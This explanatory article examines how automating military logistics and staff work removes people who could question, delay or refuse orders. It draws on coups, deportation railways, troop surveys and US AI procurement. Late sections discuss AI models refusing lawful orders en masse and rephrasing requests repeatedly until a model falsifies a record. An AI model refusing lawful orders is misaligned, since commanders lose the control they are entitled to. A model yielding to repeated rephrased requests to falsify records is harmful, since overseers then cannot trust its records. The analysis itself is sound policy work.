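# Automation of military logistics and support work, and the loss of human checkpoints

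## Military support work and the people in it who can stop an order

Support functions are the military work other than fighting: supply, transport, maintenance, intelligence processing, headquarters staff work, legal review, finance and personnel. The support workers who do this work may be soldiers or civilians. Armed forces have always needed many of them, and are now handing parts of their work to software and robots. Around 2019, Jim Perkins, a US Army reservist, argued in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that automation would reach drivers, cooks and personnel clerks long before anyone built a robot soldier, because repetitive work that takes little judgement is easier to automate and less controversial.

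Perkins was writing about jobs and retraining, but the people in those jobs can also notice that something is wrong, ask about it, delay or refuse to go on. A program that replaces them will do none of this unless someone builds it to. This is the basis for the claim that each automated support task may remove someone who could have refused an order. How much that matters depends on how often people in these jobs refuse orders and whether they refuse the right ones. A mechanic who grounds an aircraft with a cracked part may save its crew, but a supply officer who holds up a lawful request for ammunition may get soldiers killed in the unit that asked for it.

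A checkpoint is a step that cannot go forward until a person acts, which gives that person the chance to question, delay or stop it. A refuser is someone who declines to carry out an order or task, openly or by quiet delay. Both add to what Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general and theorist of war, called friction, the many small difficulties that make military action slower and harder than its planners expect. Mud and broken radios also cause friction, and commanders generally want less of it. Few checkpoints in support work were created to restrain anyone. Fuel handlers, for example, are there because aircraft need fuel.

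### How many people stand behind a combat unit

The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *The U.S. Military's Force Structure* (2021) that about one-third of US military personnel serve in major combat units. An armored brigade of the regular Army has about 4,040 soldiers of its own. Including its supporting units and its share of recruiting, training and administration brings the total to about 16,330, or about three people elsewhere for each one in the brigade. A notional squadron of twelve F-16 fighters has 420 people of its own and a total of 1,260 when support is included.

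These ratios are rough, and they err in both directions. Some "support" units fight, since the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) counts artillery and air defense among the Army's support brigades. Combat units also include support workers. The same primer lists a logistics battalion inside every armored brigade, and most of the 420 people counted with twelve fighters are clearly not pilots. The Department of War's *Defense Manpower Profile Report* (2026) uses a different division, sorting soldiers and civilians together into "forces" and "infrastructure", which covers bases, depots, schools, hospitals and headquarters. Infrastructure accounts for 29% of the Army's people in fiscal year 2026, 39% of the Marine Corps', 48% of the Air Force's and 52% of the Navy's. Those shares understate support work, because a truck company that deploys with a division counts as "forces".

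The long-term trend in the balance between combat and support troops is clearer than any single ratio. In a history of what soldiers call the tooth-to-tail ratio, McGrath found that the fighting share of deployed US forces has fallen steadily since the Second World War, while the shares for logistics and for running bases have grown. Operations therefore came to need more support workers for each fighter, though no one intended this as a safeguard.

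### One air strike, from report to release

Suppose an intelligence report points to a building that an enemy uses as a command post, and a US air commander wants to bomb it the day after tomorrow. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes the planning half of what follows.

An intelligence analyst studies the report, determines the building's location and function, and saves the evidence in an electronic folder, including information about civilian life around the building. Staff officers then nominate the target. At each level the nomination passes through, other staff check it against the no-strike list (which includes hospitals, for example), a list of targets with special restrictions, current intelligence, and the rules of engagement, which direct when and how forces may attack. The joint force commander or a delegate sets the final list, ranked by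 priority. The list usually has more targets than the available aircraft can reach, so planners draw a cut line, and targets below it will probably wait.

Next, a targeting specialist works out the type and number of weapons, the aim point and the fuse needed to produce the effect the commander wants, and estimates the harm to nearby civilians. Automated methods already do much of the arithmetic, but the specialist still chooses among the results. Judge advocates, the military's own lawyers, advise on the law of war and the rules of engagement. If the estimate of civilian harm is high enough, or the target is politically sensitive, the request goes to a higher headquarters for approval.

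Planners assign aircraft to the target and tankers to refuel them in flight. They work from requests that usually arrive at least 36 hours before the flying day begins. A production team then writes and sends the air tasking order, which tells each unit what to carry, where to aim and when to arrive. Most of this work is clerical, but no squadron flies the mission until someone has done it.

At the airfield, munitions loaders hang the bombs and set the fuses, and a fuel handler fills the tanks. A mechanic inspects the aircraft and signs it off as fit to fly, and a pilot should not fly it without that signature. The mission commander makes the last decision before the attack, and a pilot releases the weapon. By then the strike has needed an analyst, a targeting specialist, a lawyer, a planner, an order clerk, a loader, a fuel handler and a mechanic, most of whom will never meet.

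The Air Force uses a faster procedure, dynamic targeting, for targets that turn up too late for the plan. Staff may have to finish it in minutes, doing steps at the same time that they would otherwise do in sequence. The aircraft may already be in the air or waiting on alert with bombs aboard. In that case the loader, the fuel handler and the mechanic finished their work before the target was identified, so any objection they had to it would come too late to affect the strike. If an armed drone finds the target itself, approval and attack may also go ahead without lengthy coordination. The desire for speed had already reduced the checkpoints in this kind of strike before AI was involved.

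### Verifying, delaying, refusing, reporting

A person at a checkpoint can verify facts. This is mostly an official duty, and it is nearly the whole job for the analyst and the lawyer, but each worker verifies something different. The mechanic checks the aircraft and the loader checks the bomb, but neither has a duty, or usually the means, to find out whether the building is really a command post. A line of eight checkpoints may therefore include only two or three checks on the most important question, and the people further down the line have good reason to assume that someone above them has already answered it.

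Delay is different because almost nobody has a duty to cause it. A lawyer may ask for another hour and a mechanic may ground an aircraft, but most delay happens because the work needs people, who sleep, misread messages and wait for signatures. Delay can give a commander time to learn that a report was wrong, but it can also give the enemy time to move or strike first, which is why Air Force doctrine has a separate category for "time-sensitive" targets.

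The rules allow or require refusal only within narrow limits. A mechanic may, and should, refuse to certify an unsafe aircraft, and every service member must refuse certain criminal orders. Beyond that, a soldier who refuses commits an offence, while a civilian can resign or risk dismissal. The practical power to refuse is much wider than the legal right, because an order that needs people to carry it out fails if enough of them refuse. This wider power is a by-product of employing people, and the main evidence of how effective it is comes from past cases in which people refused or failed to refuse.

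Reporting afterwards is also partly a duty. Analysts must assess what a strike hit. Dan Maurer, a retired Army lieutenant colonel, advises service members to disobey an order they are confident is unlawful and to report it up the chain of command. AlterNet's *Top Joint Chiefs lawyer gives guidance on how to respond* summarizes this advice second-hand from interviews by CNN, and the advice does not prove that the law requires a report. Unofficially, everyone who took part in an operation is also a possible witness. Software can keep logs more exact than any memory, but people still have to decide what to record and read the results.

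### The duty to disobey, and what a fuel handler can know

US service members must obey lawful orders, but obedience does not excuse every crime. Under Rule for Courts-Martial 916(d), which Lawfare quotes, acting under orders is a defence unless the accused knew that the orders were unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Under the similar Red Cross standard, which ABC News (2025) quoted, subordinates are criminally responsible if they knew that the act was unlawful or should have known because it was manifestly unlawful.

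Law and oath bind service members to refuse illegal orders, according to the *Fact Sheet* from POGO, a Washington watchdog group, but this duty is hard to carry out in practice. Maurer (2026) argues in *Congress Must Define 'Unlawful Order' Under Military Law* that the law lacks clear definitions, so commanders risk giving unlawful orders and troops risk obeying them. Either mistake can lead to punishment, according to the *Sourcebook* (2025) of the Orders Project, which puts service members in touch with lawyers for this reason. Service members can also ask a judge advocate, but the military law scholar Rachel VanLandingham warned in ABC News' *Can military members refuse orders?* that those who then refuse "disobey at their peril". Refusal is harder still when a legal opinion backs the order, because the order is then hard to call manifestly unlawful. The same explainer describes a classified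 Justice Department memo on US strikes against drug traffickers that makes refusal exceedingly difficult.

An order can be unlawful without being "manifestly" unlawful. *Trump has put the military in an impossible situation*, a column in the Deccan Herald, compares two cases. Shooting a prisoner is plainly illegal to anyone present. Bombing a house thought to hold insurgents is not plainly illegal, because its legality depends on what the attackers know about the people inside and what they expect to gain.

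A fuel handler might be ordered to put a certain number of pounds of fuel into an aircraft by six o'clock, and nothing in that order is unlawful on its face. Even if the target were a school, the fuel handler would not know it or have any reason to, and so would have no basis for applying the legal test. The same is true of the loader, the mechanic, and a clerk who forwards a message without seeing the target folder. The analyst, the targeting specialist, the lawyer and the mission commander do see enough to apply the test, at least some of the time.

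*Reforming Military Obedience* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that the rules on what soldiers may lawfully do only partly reflect the legal limits on a government's power to go to war. This gap affects even the people who can stop an order. A government could start an illegal war and sustain it through thousands of orders to move fuel and repair engines, each unobjectionable in itself.

Low-level support workers also matter. Some can infer the purpose of an order from their own task. A driver told to deliver ammunition to a square full of protesters in the driver's own capital can probably tell what it is for without seeing a target folder. People also refuse orders out of conscience, politics or fear, which have little to do with court-martial rules. But automating an analyst's or lawyer's work puts at risk a check that the law relies on, whereas automating a fuel handler's work removes a power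 to obstruct that the law mostly does not recognise. That power can stop a lawful order as easily as an unlawful one.

### Three degrees of automation

How much of this survives automation depends on what the software may do without a person.

In the mildest form of automation, a decision-support system analyses data and recommends an action, which a person accepts or rejects. A supply program might propose an order for 400 brake pads, for example, but the order is not placed until a sergeant approves it. An arrangement in which a system cannot act until a person approves is called having a human in the loop. The checkpoint remains, at least formally, but *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, warns that a commander who approves a recommendation without understanding the grounds for it has no meaningful control. As a remedy, it describes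 how Australian gunners let a computer work out their firing data, then check the result by hand against maps and safety limits before they fire. The check takes up some of the time the computer saved, and it works only while the gunners can still do the calculations themselves.

At the next stage of automation, software acts unless someone stops it, an arrangement often called "human on the loop". The order for brake pads goes out at midnight unless the sergeant has cancelled it. This reverses the effect of doing nothing. A sergeant who is doubtful, busy or asleep now lets the order through, where previously the same inaction would have held it up. Strictly, there is no longer a checkpoint, because the order can proceed without anyone's approval. The sergeant can no longer refuse by quietly delaying, and has to override the system openly, within a time limit and probably with a name attached.

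Finally, software may act with no one watching. A sensor registers low stock, a warehouse robot ships the parts, and a person learns of it from a monthly summary, if at all. The only checks are then those the designers built in, and people keep only one of the four human powers, reporting afterwards.

Debate over military AI focuses on keeping people in control when lethal force is used, and the Australian article calls that control non-negotiable. An air force could meet this requirement by having a human commander approve every strike, and still automate fuelling, loading and the issuing of orders.

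AI agents make this more likely. These are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, using other software. Older programs tended to replace one step and hand the result to the next person. An agent could take the approved target list, match aircraft to targets, find the tankers, draft the tasking order and present it all for one signature. This arrangement counts as the mildest of the three because a human is in the loop. But one officer now approves all the work that a planner, a tanker scheduler and an order clerk used to divide among themselves, and has to catch whatever any of them might have caught.

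## When support workers refused, delayed or complied

The best-known cases of support workers stopping an armed force come from failed coups. In a coup, two authorities give conflicting orders, so a clerk or a train driver can disobey one by obeying the other. That is easier than defying the only government, so these cases make refusal look easier than it usually is. There are also fewer accounts of successful coups, in which clerks and drivers did what the new rulers told them.

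### Railway and telegraph workers in the Kornilov affair, 1917

In late August 1917 (September in the modern calendar), General Lavr Kornilov, the commander of the Russian army, sent cavalry by train towards Petrograd, then the capital. Alexander Kerensky, the head of the Provisional Government, dismissed Kornilov and ordered the troops to halt, but Kornilov ordered them on. Historians still disagree about whether Kornilov meant to seize power or believed that Kerensky wanted the troops there. The executive committee of the railway workers' union told staff across the network to delay the troop trains by any means, including sending them down the wrong lines, walking off the job and taking up track.

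The Bolshevik leader Leon Trotsky, in *The History of the Russian Revolution*, gives a detailed but partisan account of what followed. At Luga, a station on the way to the capital, railway workers told General Krymov, who commanded the advance, that they were short of locomotives. Krymov threatened them with bayonets and gave them half an hour, and the locomotives appeared after some delay. The trains still could not leave, because damage and abandoned wagons blocked the line ahead and would take a day to clear. Threats had overcome the workers' refusal but could not quickly reopen the line. Elsewhere, railway staff sent regiments to the wrong divisions and guns down dead ends, until Krymov's force was scattered over eight railways. Telegraph clerks held back Kornilov's orders or passed copies to the committee defending the capital.

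The delay left Kornilov's troops sitting in stations, where delegates from the capital could reach them. The delegates told them that there was no rising in Petrograd to put down and that their own commander was the rebel. The soldiers held meetings, and some arrested their officers. Hardly anyone fired a shot. The historian Lewis Siegelbaum, in *Kornilov Affair*, counts the railway workers among three key groups of defenders, alongside armed factory workers and part of the Petrograd garrison. According to *Rise and Fall of Democracy in Russia*, Kornilov's side had expected trouble on the railways and sent an engineering battalion ahead to deal with it, but had never asked its own soldiers whether they would fight. The plot was also weak, as the division that was to strike first had 1,350 fighters and was 600 rifles short. The delay alone did not defeat the troops, since a force that wanted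 to fight could have got off the trains and walked. The railway workers probably determined how quickly the advance failed, and perhaps that it failed without bloodshed.

Kornilov's supporters also used delay. The commandant at Vyborg, a garrison town near the capital, withheld a telegram about the mutiny from the troops for a day. When sailors found the telegram, they shot him and two other officers.

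The railway union used its power again after the Bolsheviks took over that autumn. It threatened to stop the trains unless they shared government with other socialist parties, and the Bolsheviks eventually gave three ministries to one of those parties. They also encouraged a rival union, and in March 1918, having survived the threat, they dissolved the old union's executive committee.

### Civil servants and the central bank in the Kapp Putsch, 1920

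In March 1920 a brigade of about 5,000 men marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official from East Prussia, as chancellor of Germany. The first important refusal helped the coup. The defence minister had asked his generals to defend the elected government, but nearly all of them refused to fire on fellow soldiers, so the ministers fled.

*Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920* (Brecht, 1966) describes how Brecht, a civil servant in the chancellery, refused to work for Kapp in front of two soldiers carrying hand grenades, then left with all the metal stamps in his overcoat. Before the troops arrived, he had remembered how bare earlier revolutionary decrees looked without an official stamp. Other officials withheld their signatures. The Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, refused Kapp's request for ten million marks because no authorised official had signed it, and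 the cashier would not accept Kapp's own signature.

Meanwhile the government and the trade unions had called a general strike. As many as 12 million people stopped work. Berlin lost its gas, water and electricity, and military units there could communicate only by courier. Kapp gave up on the fifth day.

Brecht credits the collapse equally to the shallowness of the venture, working-class resistance and the loyalty of most top ministry officials. The archive German History in Documents and Images also credits both officials and strikers. Brecht was one of the loyal officials and may overrate them a little, since many senior civil servants avoided taking sides and those in the eastern provinces obeyed Kapp. The missing stamps and signatures denied Kapp money and the appearance of legality, but it was the strike that made Berlin ungovernable, by cutting off water to everyone in the city. In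 the Ruhr, the unrest grew into an uprising that the army put down by force.

Brecht also explains why the same officials did not resist in this way twelve years later. In 1920 Kapp was attacking the constitutional president, whereas the president himself appointed Franz von Papen and then Adolf Hitler as chancellor. Most ministry officials sided with the president both times, so the loyalty that protected the republic from Kapp's coup did not protect it from a chancellor who took office legally.

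### Conscripts and aircrews in the Algiers putsch, 1961

Four retired French generals seized Algiers in April 1961 to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up French Algeria. They had elite paratroopers, but most of the army in Algeria consisted of conscripts who wanted to go home. De Gaulle broadcast an order not to obey the generals, which conscripts heard directly on transistor radios. Many then refused orders from officers who backed the putsch, or carried them out badly. Aircrews flew transport planes to mainland France, and some who stayed reported mechanical faults. This deprived the generals of planes they would have needed for the paratroop drop on Paris that the government feared.

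The putsch collapsed within five days, and one soldier died. The conscripts and aircrews helped defeat it, as did the many senior commanders who had declined to join. Of the refusals by support workers in these coups, the removal of the transport planes comes closest to being decisive by itself, because the generals had no other way to reach France quickly. But here too, a man on the other side used delay. General Jean-Louis Nicot, a senior officer of the French air staff, later went to prison for helping the plotters, in part by holding up orders for the government's counter-attack.

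### Dockworkers and arms cargoes

Dockworkers who refuse to handle arms usually do so without orders from a rival government. In May 2019 dockworkers in Genoa refused to load electricity generators onto the Bahri Yanbu, a Saudi cargo ship, because they believed that Saudi forces would use them in the war in Yemen. The ship left without the generators, but with weapons loaded in Antwerp. In June 2025 dockworkers at Fos-sur-Mer, near Marseille, refused to load parts for machine-gun ammunition belts bound for Israel, and the ship sailed without them. The French government had maintained that it licensed such parts only for re-export, not for use by Israeli forces.

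Neither refusal changed the course of a war. A cargo that one port refuses can go through another, or by air. The dockworkers had the advantage of being unionized civilians, so they risked wages more than prison. They also knew what they were handling. At Fos-sur-Mer, journalists had reported the contents of the containers beforehand, but a fuel handler at an airfield seldom gets that kind of information.

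In March 2022, workers at Pisa airport refused to load a flight when they found that it carried weapons for Ukraine, which Russia had just invaded. They had the same kind of union and the same objection to war as the dockworkers in Genoa, but their refusal hindered a country defending itself. People who approve of the other refusals may feel differently about this one.

### The railways that carried people to the death camps

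The Deutsche Reichsbahn, the German state railway, employed about 1.4 million people in the middle of the Second World War. It carried roughly three million Jews to ghettos, camps and killing sites. The historian Raul Hilberg showed in *The Destruction of the European Jews* (1961) and later studies how ordinary most of this work was. Clerks drew up timetables for "special trains" and billed the SS, which ran the deportations, for one-way tickets at third-class fares, with a discount for large groups and free travel for children under four. Historians have found very few railway employees who refused to take part.

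Many of these people could infer what the trains were for. Crews brought full trains to Treblinka and took empty ones away, though the place was too small to house the people they delivered. Others did work that seemed harmless in itself, such as repairing a locomotive or setting a signal. Walter Stier, who had scheduled special trains in occupied Poland, told the filmmaker Claude Lanzmann decades later that he had been too busy at his desk to know what happened at their destinations. The division of labour made this easy to claim, whether or not it was true.

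The deportations depended on railway work as much as Kornilov's advance had, so skills and equipment do not explain why the Russian railway workers refused and the German ones complied. The Russian workers had a union and a government that wanted the trains stopped. They also had a grievance of their own, since, as Trotsky notes, Kornilov planned to put the railways under martial law. The German regime had destroyed the unions in 1933, faced no rival government at home and did not threaten the railwaymen themselves, some of whom agreed with what it was doing.

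Dutch railway workers first complied and later refused. They ran deportation trains through the Netherlands for two years with little resistance. They could have refused all along, but did so only in September 1944, when the Dutch government in exile asked them to strike to help an Allied advance. About 30,000 took part. The strike did little to stop the German army, because the Germans brought in their own railway staff and kept military trains running. The Germans also punished the strike by blocking food shipments to the western Netherlands, which contributed to a famine.

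### Research on defection

Single cases can support almost any conclusion, so political scientists have compared large numbers of them. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. They argue that this is partly because unarmed movements attract more people from more parts of society, so soldiers and police are more likely to have friends or relatives in the crowd and to disobey orders to attack it.

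Critics have disputed both how the campaigns were counted and why they succeeded. In *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020), Alexei Anisin added campaigns that he thought the original list had missed and separated out movements whose members rioted or threw stones, which reduced the advantage of strict nonviolence. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns had fallen below 34% in the preceding decade, which suggests that governments had learned to deal with them. It is also hard to tell whether defection causes success. If soldiers change sides because they see that a government is about to fall, defection will accompany success even where it contributed little.

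Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*, a book about military coups, centres on that last possibility. Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups, explained its argument to Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Soldiers mostly want to avoid killing one another and to end up on the winning side, so the plotters try to convince everyone that they have already won, typically by capturing a radio station and announcing it. A coup may need only a tenth of the army if the rest are unsure what their colleagues think and stand aside.

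If Singh is right, telegraph clerks and radio technicians have influence far out of proportion to their numbers, because they affect what everyone else believes. Kornilov's soldiers changed sides once they learned that the government had dismissed him, and de Gaulle's conscripts could hear him on their radios. Singh's argument also gives a reason to doubt passive resistance, since someone who quietly stays at home during a coup may be helping whoever looks strongest.

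Chenoweth and Stephan studied defections by soldiers and police, and Singh studied officers and the troops they command, so neither line of research provides much direct evidence about fuel handlers or supply clerks. No comparable count exists of how often military support workers have refused orders, or how often their refusals made a difference.

### What US troops say they would do

In June 2025, the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty US service members about unlawful orders. Carpenter and Santoso report in *Just follow orders or obey the law?* that only 9% said they would "obey any order". Another 9% did not know and 2% declined to comment. UMass Amherst (2025) describes the remaining 80% as understanding their duty to uphold the law even against orders. Asked to describe an unlawful order in their own words, 26% mentioned harming civilians,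 the most common answer.

Far more troops agreed with the principle than said they would act on it. When Carpenter and Santoso asked about particular orders, such as torturing prisoners, shooting or starving civilians, or launching a nuclear attack on a city, only between a third and a half of the troops said they would refuse. Of those who got the nuclear question first, 69% said they would obey, compared with 56% of those who had first answered questions about the duty to disobey. In a separate test, a reminder that shooting civilians violates international law raised willingness to disobey by 8 points. If a few questions can change answers this much, many respondents probably had no settled view. These shifts also suggest that training could change a good deal with little effort.

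Actual behaviour may differ from either figure, partly because people may give the answer they think respectable. Carpenter, who directs the lab, calls what troops would do under pressure "a murkier question" in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*. A survey of 1,470 US service academy students in 2019 and 2020 included a list experiment, which hides individual views by asking people how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. In that experiment, many cadets supported following civilian orders even when the orders were at odds with democratic traditions.

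An experiment with Dutch university students found a much larger gap between predicted and actual compliance. *To Defy or Not to Defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) reports that an experimenter asked 149 students to write a message recruiting others for a plainly unethical study. More than three-quarters did so. When the researchers described the situation to 138 other students, fewer than 4% predicted that they would comply. The students who were asked to write the message hardly knew the experimenter. Soldiers have much more to lose by refusing, because they can face a court martial, but they also have more training in what the law forbids.

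The consequences of refusing may also have changed since the survey. In November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress told troops in a video that they must refuse illegal orders. President Trump called this seditious, and the Defense Department announced an investigation of one of the six, according to POGO. That may frighten some troops who would otherwise refuse, while others learned about the duty from the dispute.

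Polls about a particular war are even weaker evidence of whether people would refuse. Responsible Statecraft's *Plurality of active-duty service members oppose Iran war* (2026) covers a poll by a progressive veterans' group in which 49% of serving members, veterans and their relatives opposed the use of the military in the war with Iran. A mechanic can oppose a war and still repair aircraft for it every day. Some of those who told the Massachusetts researchers that they would resist said they would ask questions, create diversions or fall "violently ill" instead of saying no.

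### How much do numbers matter?

People worry about automation because an operation that needs many people seems harder to misuse than one that needs few. A simple model shows when this is true.

Suppose that an order needs n people, that every one of them is indispensable, and that each refuses with probability p regardless of what the others do. The order succeeds only if all n comply, which has probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one person refuses and stops it is therefore

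1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, this chance is nearly 100% for 2,000 people and 18% for 20. For the eight people in the air strike described earlier, it is about 8%. On these assumptions, cutting a workforce from 2,000 to 20 removes most of the protection against a bad order.

The same arithmetic applies to lawful orders. Suppose that each person wrongly blocks a lawful order one time in a thousand, out of fear, confusion or spite. An operation that needs 2,000 indispensable people would then fail 86% of the time, and one that needs 20 would fail only 2% of the time. Armies of many thousands do move, so either few of their members are indispensable or refusals are far rarer than this. Refusals probably are far rarer among people who cannot see what an order is for. If each fuel handler has a one in 100,000 chance of refusing, even 2,000 of them have only a 2% chance of stopping anything. One officer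 in the right place may be a better safeguard than all of them, as when Stanislav Petrov judged a Soviet system's warning of incoming missiles to be false in 1983.

More realistically, a leader needs most people to comply, but not all. Suppose 75% is enough and each person complies with probability 0.7. With 20 people, the leader needs at least 15 and gets them about 42% of the time. With 2,000, the leader needs 1,500 and can expect about 1,400. Chance variation will almost never make up a difference of 100, so the leader almost always fails. But if each person complies with probability 0.8, the leader succeeds about 80% of the time with 20 people and almost always with 2,000.

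A large number of people thus makes the result more certain, whether the average person tends to comply or refuse. Large numbers restrain a leader only if average compliance is below what the leader needs. The Marquis de Condorcet found the same pattern for juries in 1785. A large jury voting by majority will almost surely reach the right verdict if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and the wrong one if each is more likely to be wrong. The Reichsbahn's 1.4 million employees were no obstacle to the deportations because nearly all were willing to do the work.

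When the number of people likely to comply is close to the number a leader needs, small changes in willingness can greatly change the leader's chance of success. If 20 people each independently complied at the 69% rate from the nuclear question, a leader who needed 15 of them would succeed about 38% of the time. At the 56% rate recorded after the questions about duty, the leader would succeed about 7% of the time.

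Automation can have an equally sharp effect in the other direction. If software that always complies replaces 500 of the 2,000 people who each comply with probability 0.7, the leader needs only 1,000 of the remaining 1,500 and can expect 1,050. Success goes from almost impossible to more than 99% likely, although three-quarters of the staff are still human and no more obedient than before. Replacing just one person in six raises expected compliance to the 75% the leader needs. A leader who could choose which jobs to automate would need to replace even fewer people, by starting with those most likely to object.

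### Substitutes, shared opinions and copies of one model

Few workers are irreplaceable. In the earlier case, where all 2,000 jobs are essential and each person refuses with probability 1%, the operation is almost certain to stop. If every job has one substitute, who is equally likely to refuse, a job goes undone only when both people refuse, which happens one time in 10,000. The chance that the operation stops falls to 18%, the same as for 20 people without substitutes. The Germans had substitutes for the Dutch railway workers of 1944, but Kapp had none for millions of strikers and could not have trained any in five days. Refusal is therefore most effective when it is widespread or the work is highly skilled, and when the leader is in a hurry.

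The model also assumed that people decide independently, but they read the same news and have the same commanders. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans' Support of President's Sole Authority* describes a survey that was running during a bombing campaign against Iran. During the survey, the campaign moved many people in the same direction at once, and support among Americans with military training for the president's sole control of nuclear weapons fell by 10 points.

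A large group can be a much weaker check on a leader when its members share opinions. For example, troops might each comply with probability 0.9 when an order looks acceptable and 0.5 when it looks outrageous. If half of all questionable orders fall into each category, average compliance is 0.7, but a leader who needs 75% of the troops to comply will succeed about half the time, whether there are 20 of them or 2,000. The outcome then depends mainly on how the order looks to the troops, which a leader can influence by controlling the news or citing a favourable legal opinion.

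Refusing also becomes easier once someone else has refused. Carpenter and Santoso cite research by the criminologist Eva Whitehead, who found this in real cases of troops disobeying illegal orders. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, shows how changing one person can stop such a chain. Suppose that among 100 workers, one will refuse without any example, another will refuse once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up refusing. If a machine that always complies replaces the worker who needed one example, the first worker still refuses, but nobody else sees enough refusals to join in, so there is one refusal instead of 100.

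An armed force could also replace many different people with copies of one AI model. If every copy responds to an order in the same way, 2,000 copies restrain a leader no more than one does.

| Chance that the order succeeds | 20 people | 2,000 people | Any number of identical copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must comply; each does so with probability 0.99 | 82% | almost 0% | 99% |
| 75% must comply; each does so with probability 0.7 | 42% | almost 0% | 70% |
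| 75% must comply; each does so with probability 0.8 | 80% | almost 100% | 80% |

The copies can be the stronger check. In the last row, a leader with 2,000 fairly obedient people almost always succeeds, whereas one who depends on the copies fails a fifth of the time. A developer could also train a model to reject plainly criminal orders far more reliably than the troops in the Massachusetts survey said they would. All the copies would then refuse together, and nobody could make them comply by threatening them with violence. But if the developer got the training wrong, they would all refuse the same lawful order, perhaps during a battle.

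In practice, copies of a model do not behave quite identically, because small differences in wording or random settings can change the output. This can help a person who orders a record falsified. Asking a human clerk 2,000 times would attract attention, but the same person could put the request to a model 2,000 times in slightly different words and may need only one success. If the model refuses 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, at least one attempt is practically certain to work. The same formula explains why 2,000 independent people are so hard to command.

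## What armed forces are buying and what doctrine requires of people

The arithmetic of replacing people matters only if armed forces are replacing them, and the fullest public record of what they buy is American. On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) issued an AI strategy in which Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). Two of its seven "pace-setting projects" deal with office work. GenAI.mil gives about three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models, and Enterprise Agents is supposed to work out how to build AI agents quickly for administrative tasks. Another project, Agent Network, would use agents in planning and decision support, from campaign design to striking targets.

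Hegseth's orders to remove delays affect checkpoints more directly than the projects do. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and listed testing, certification, security approvals, contracting and hiring among the possible "blockers". He also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not fixed by statute. An office that refuses a request for data from the Pentagon's AI office must justify its decision to an under secretary within seven days.

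He also told staff to redesign their work as if today's AI had existed when they first organised it. This is a sensible way to find pointless paperwork, but staff will probably also drop any signature whose official purpose was clerical, even if it gave someone a chance to object.

### Maven becomes permanent

US forces use the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir, to combine intelligence data, select targets and, increasingly, manage logistics. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make it a program of record by the end of September, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). A program of record is a permanent programme with its own place in the budget, so it is harder to cancel than an experiment. The Defense Department had signed a five-year contract for Maven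 in May 2024 that capped spending at $480 million, and a year later it raised the cap to nearly $1.3 billion. Actual spending may be lower.

A senior Pentagon official told a conference that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, and gave the war with Iran as one cause of the growth (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). From 1 October, Marines at every level of the listed commands could get accounts (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, said in September that Maven is now also used for logistics, supply chains, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

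Putting supply and targeting on one platform could affect refusal in two ways. A supply officer with the right permissions might see what an order is for, which the fuel handler in the air strike described earlier could not. A commander could also see at once which unit was holding up an order, which would make deliberate delay harder to hide.

In November 2026 Stanley's office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, became the Super Intelligence Office after President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Existing programmes continue under the new name, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Vincent's *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) explains that the change alters no regulations and marks no technical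 advance. The redesigned website names only two of the office's officials. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs Maven, although Feinberg's March memo had promised "clear lines of accountability" for the system.

### Money requested and money approved

Most of the AI money requested for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, is for computing. The Pentagon asked for $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of secure data centres and the chips to fill them, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig gives a figure of $46 billion for what it describes as a multi-year investment in a "sovereign AI arsenal", which may explain the difference. Officials want their own data centres partly because they cannot train models on classified data in commercial ones. The same chips could be used to forecast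 demand for spare parts or to look for targets, so it is hard to tell from the request how much support work the Pentagon means to automate.

Congress may not provide the money in this form. The request relied on a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). On 23 November, Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, said Congress was out of time for it (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026).

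Senators on the Senate Appropriations Committee have proposed moving nearly $69 billion of these requests into the ordinary annual budget. The committee's *Defense, 2027* lists missile defence, F-35 fighters and drones among the programmes that would benefit. The committee also considers one-time money slow to take effect. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* reports that almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation law, the government had committed only half of the law's defence funds. Announced totals are therefore a poor guide to what units will have in the next year or two.

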